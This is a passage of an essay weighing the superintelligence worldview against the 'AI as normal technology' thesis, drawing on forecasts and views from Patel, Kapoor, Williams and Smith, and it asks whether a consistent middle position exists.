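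The superintelligence worldview is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can postpone the date. Individual forecasts are easier to disprove. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030. If it has not arrived by then, his forecast will have been wrong, but others will still be able to predict it for a later date, such as 2035.

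Both camps could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on which indicators to look for. Narayanan and Kapoor have taken part in several attempts to find them. It would help most if each side wrote down its probability for each result before anyone knew the outcome. That would fix the likelihood ratio while neither side had a reason to adjust it.

### Is there a consistent middle position?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can combine the two worldviews without producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They suggest that readers looking for a moderate view may find it in the thesis itself. The thesis compares AI to electricity, and its expectations for jobs seem to be at the more aggressive end of the range among economists in the field.

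Some combinations of claims are inconsistent. For example, AI cannot automate most of the economy within two years if firms will need decades to reorganise around it. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their economic argument without their safety argument, as the journalist Derek Thompson does. The claims therefore depend on one another less than their warning suggests, and each combination needs to be checked separately.

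AI could be a normal technology for now and stop being one later. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement by members of both camps, describes AI before "strong AGI" as mostly a normal tool. The signatories expect existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028, but they expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029. They could agree on this because they mainly disagree about what happens afterwards. Similarly, Patel has argued for a year and a half that today's models learn too poorly to automate most office work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

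Dan Williams offers another middle position. He divides the superintelligence perspective into three claims:

1. Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

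Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Williams is inclined to doubt the speed and scale, partly because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't count against the direction, and that none of them is conclusive. He also admits that the people he affectionately calls crazy have the better record of predicting AI capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. He concludes that collective decisions should give heavy weight to the possibility that the "crazy" people are right.

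His position is consistent, and Narayanan and Kapoor already share much of it. They expect AI to do more and more AI research, capabilities to keep growing, and the economy to eventually change radically. But none of the three claims is about control, so someone could accept the direction of all three and still think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that people will keep AI systems from becoming too powerful.

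The speed of a change can also matter more than its direction. A town has time to build walls if the sea rises by a metre in a century, but people drown if it rises that much in an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions having time to notice failures and respond. Their case for safety could therefore fail even if they are right about the direction of change and wrong only about its speed.

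In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) writes that he increasingly doubts that discussions of AI safety focus on the right questions. Nearly all the discussions he comes across are about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion.

A person can also be in the middle without combining the worldviews, by being unsure which is right. A minister can, without contradiction, give the superintelligence worldview a 30% chance of being right and the thesis 70%. However, she can't turn that uncertainty into policy by choosing a halfway measure, because a weak attempt to restrict powerful AI to a few companies might fail to contain a superintelligence and still give those companies control of the market.
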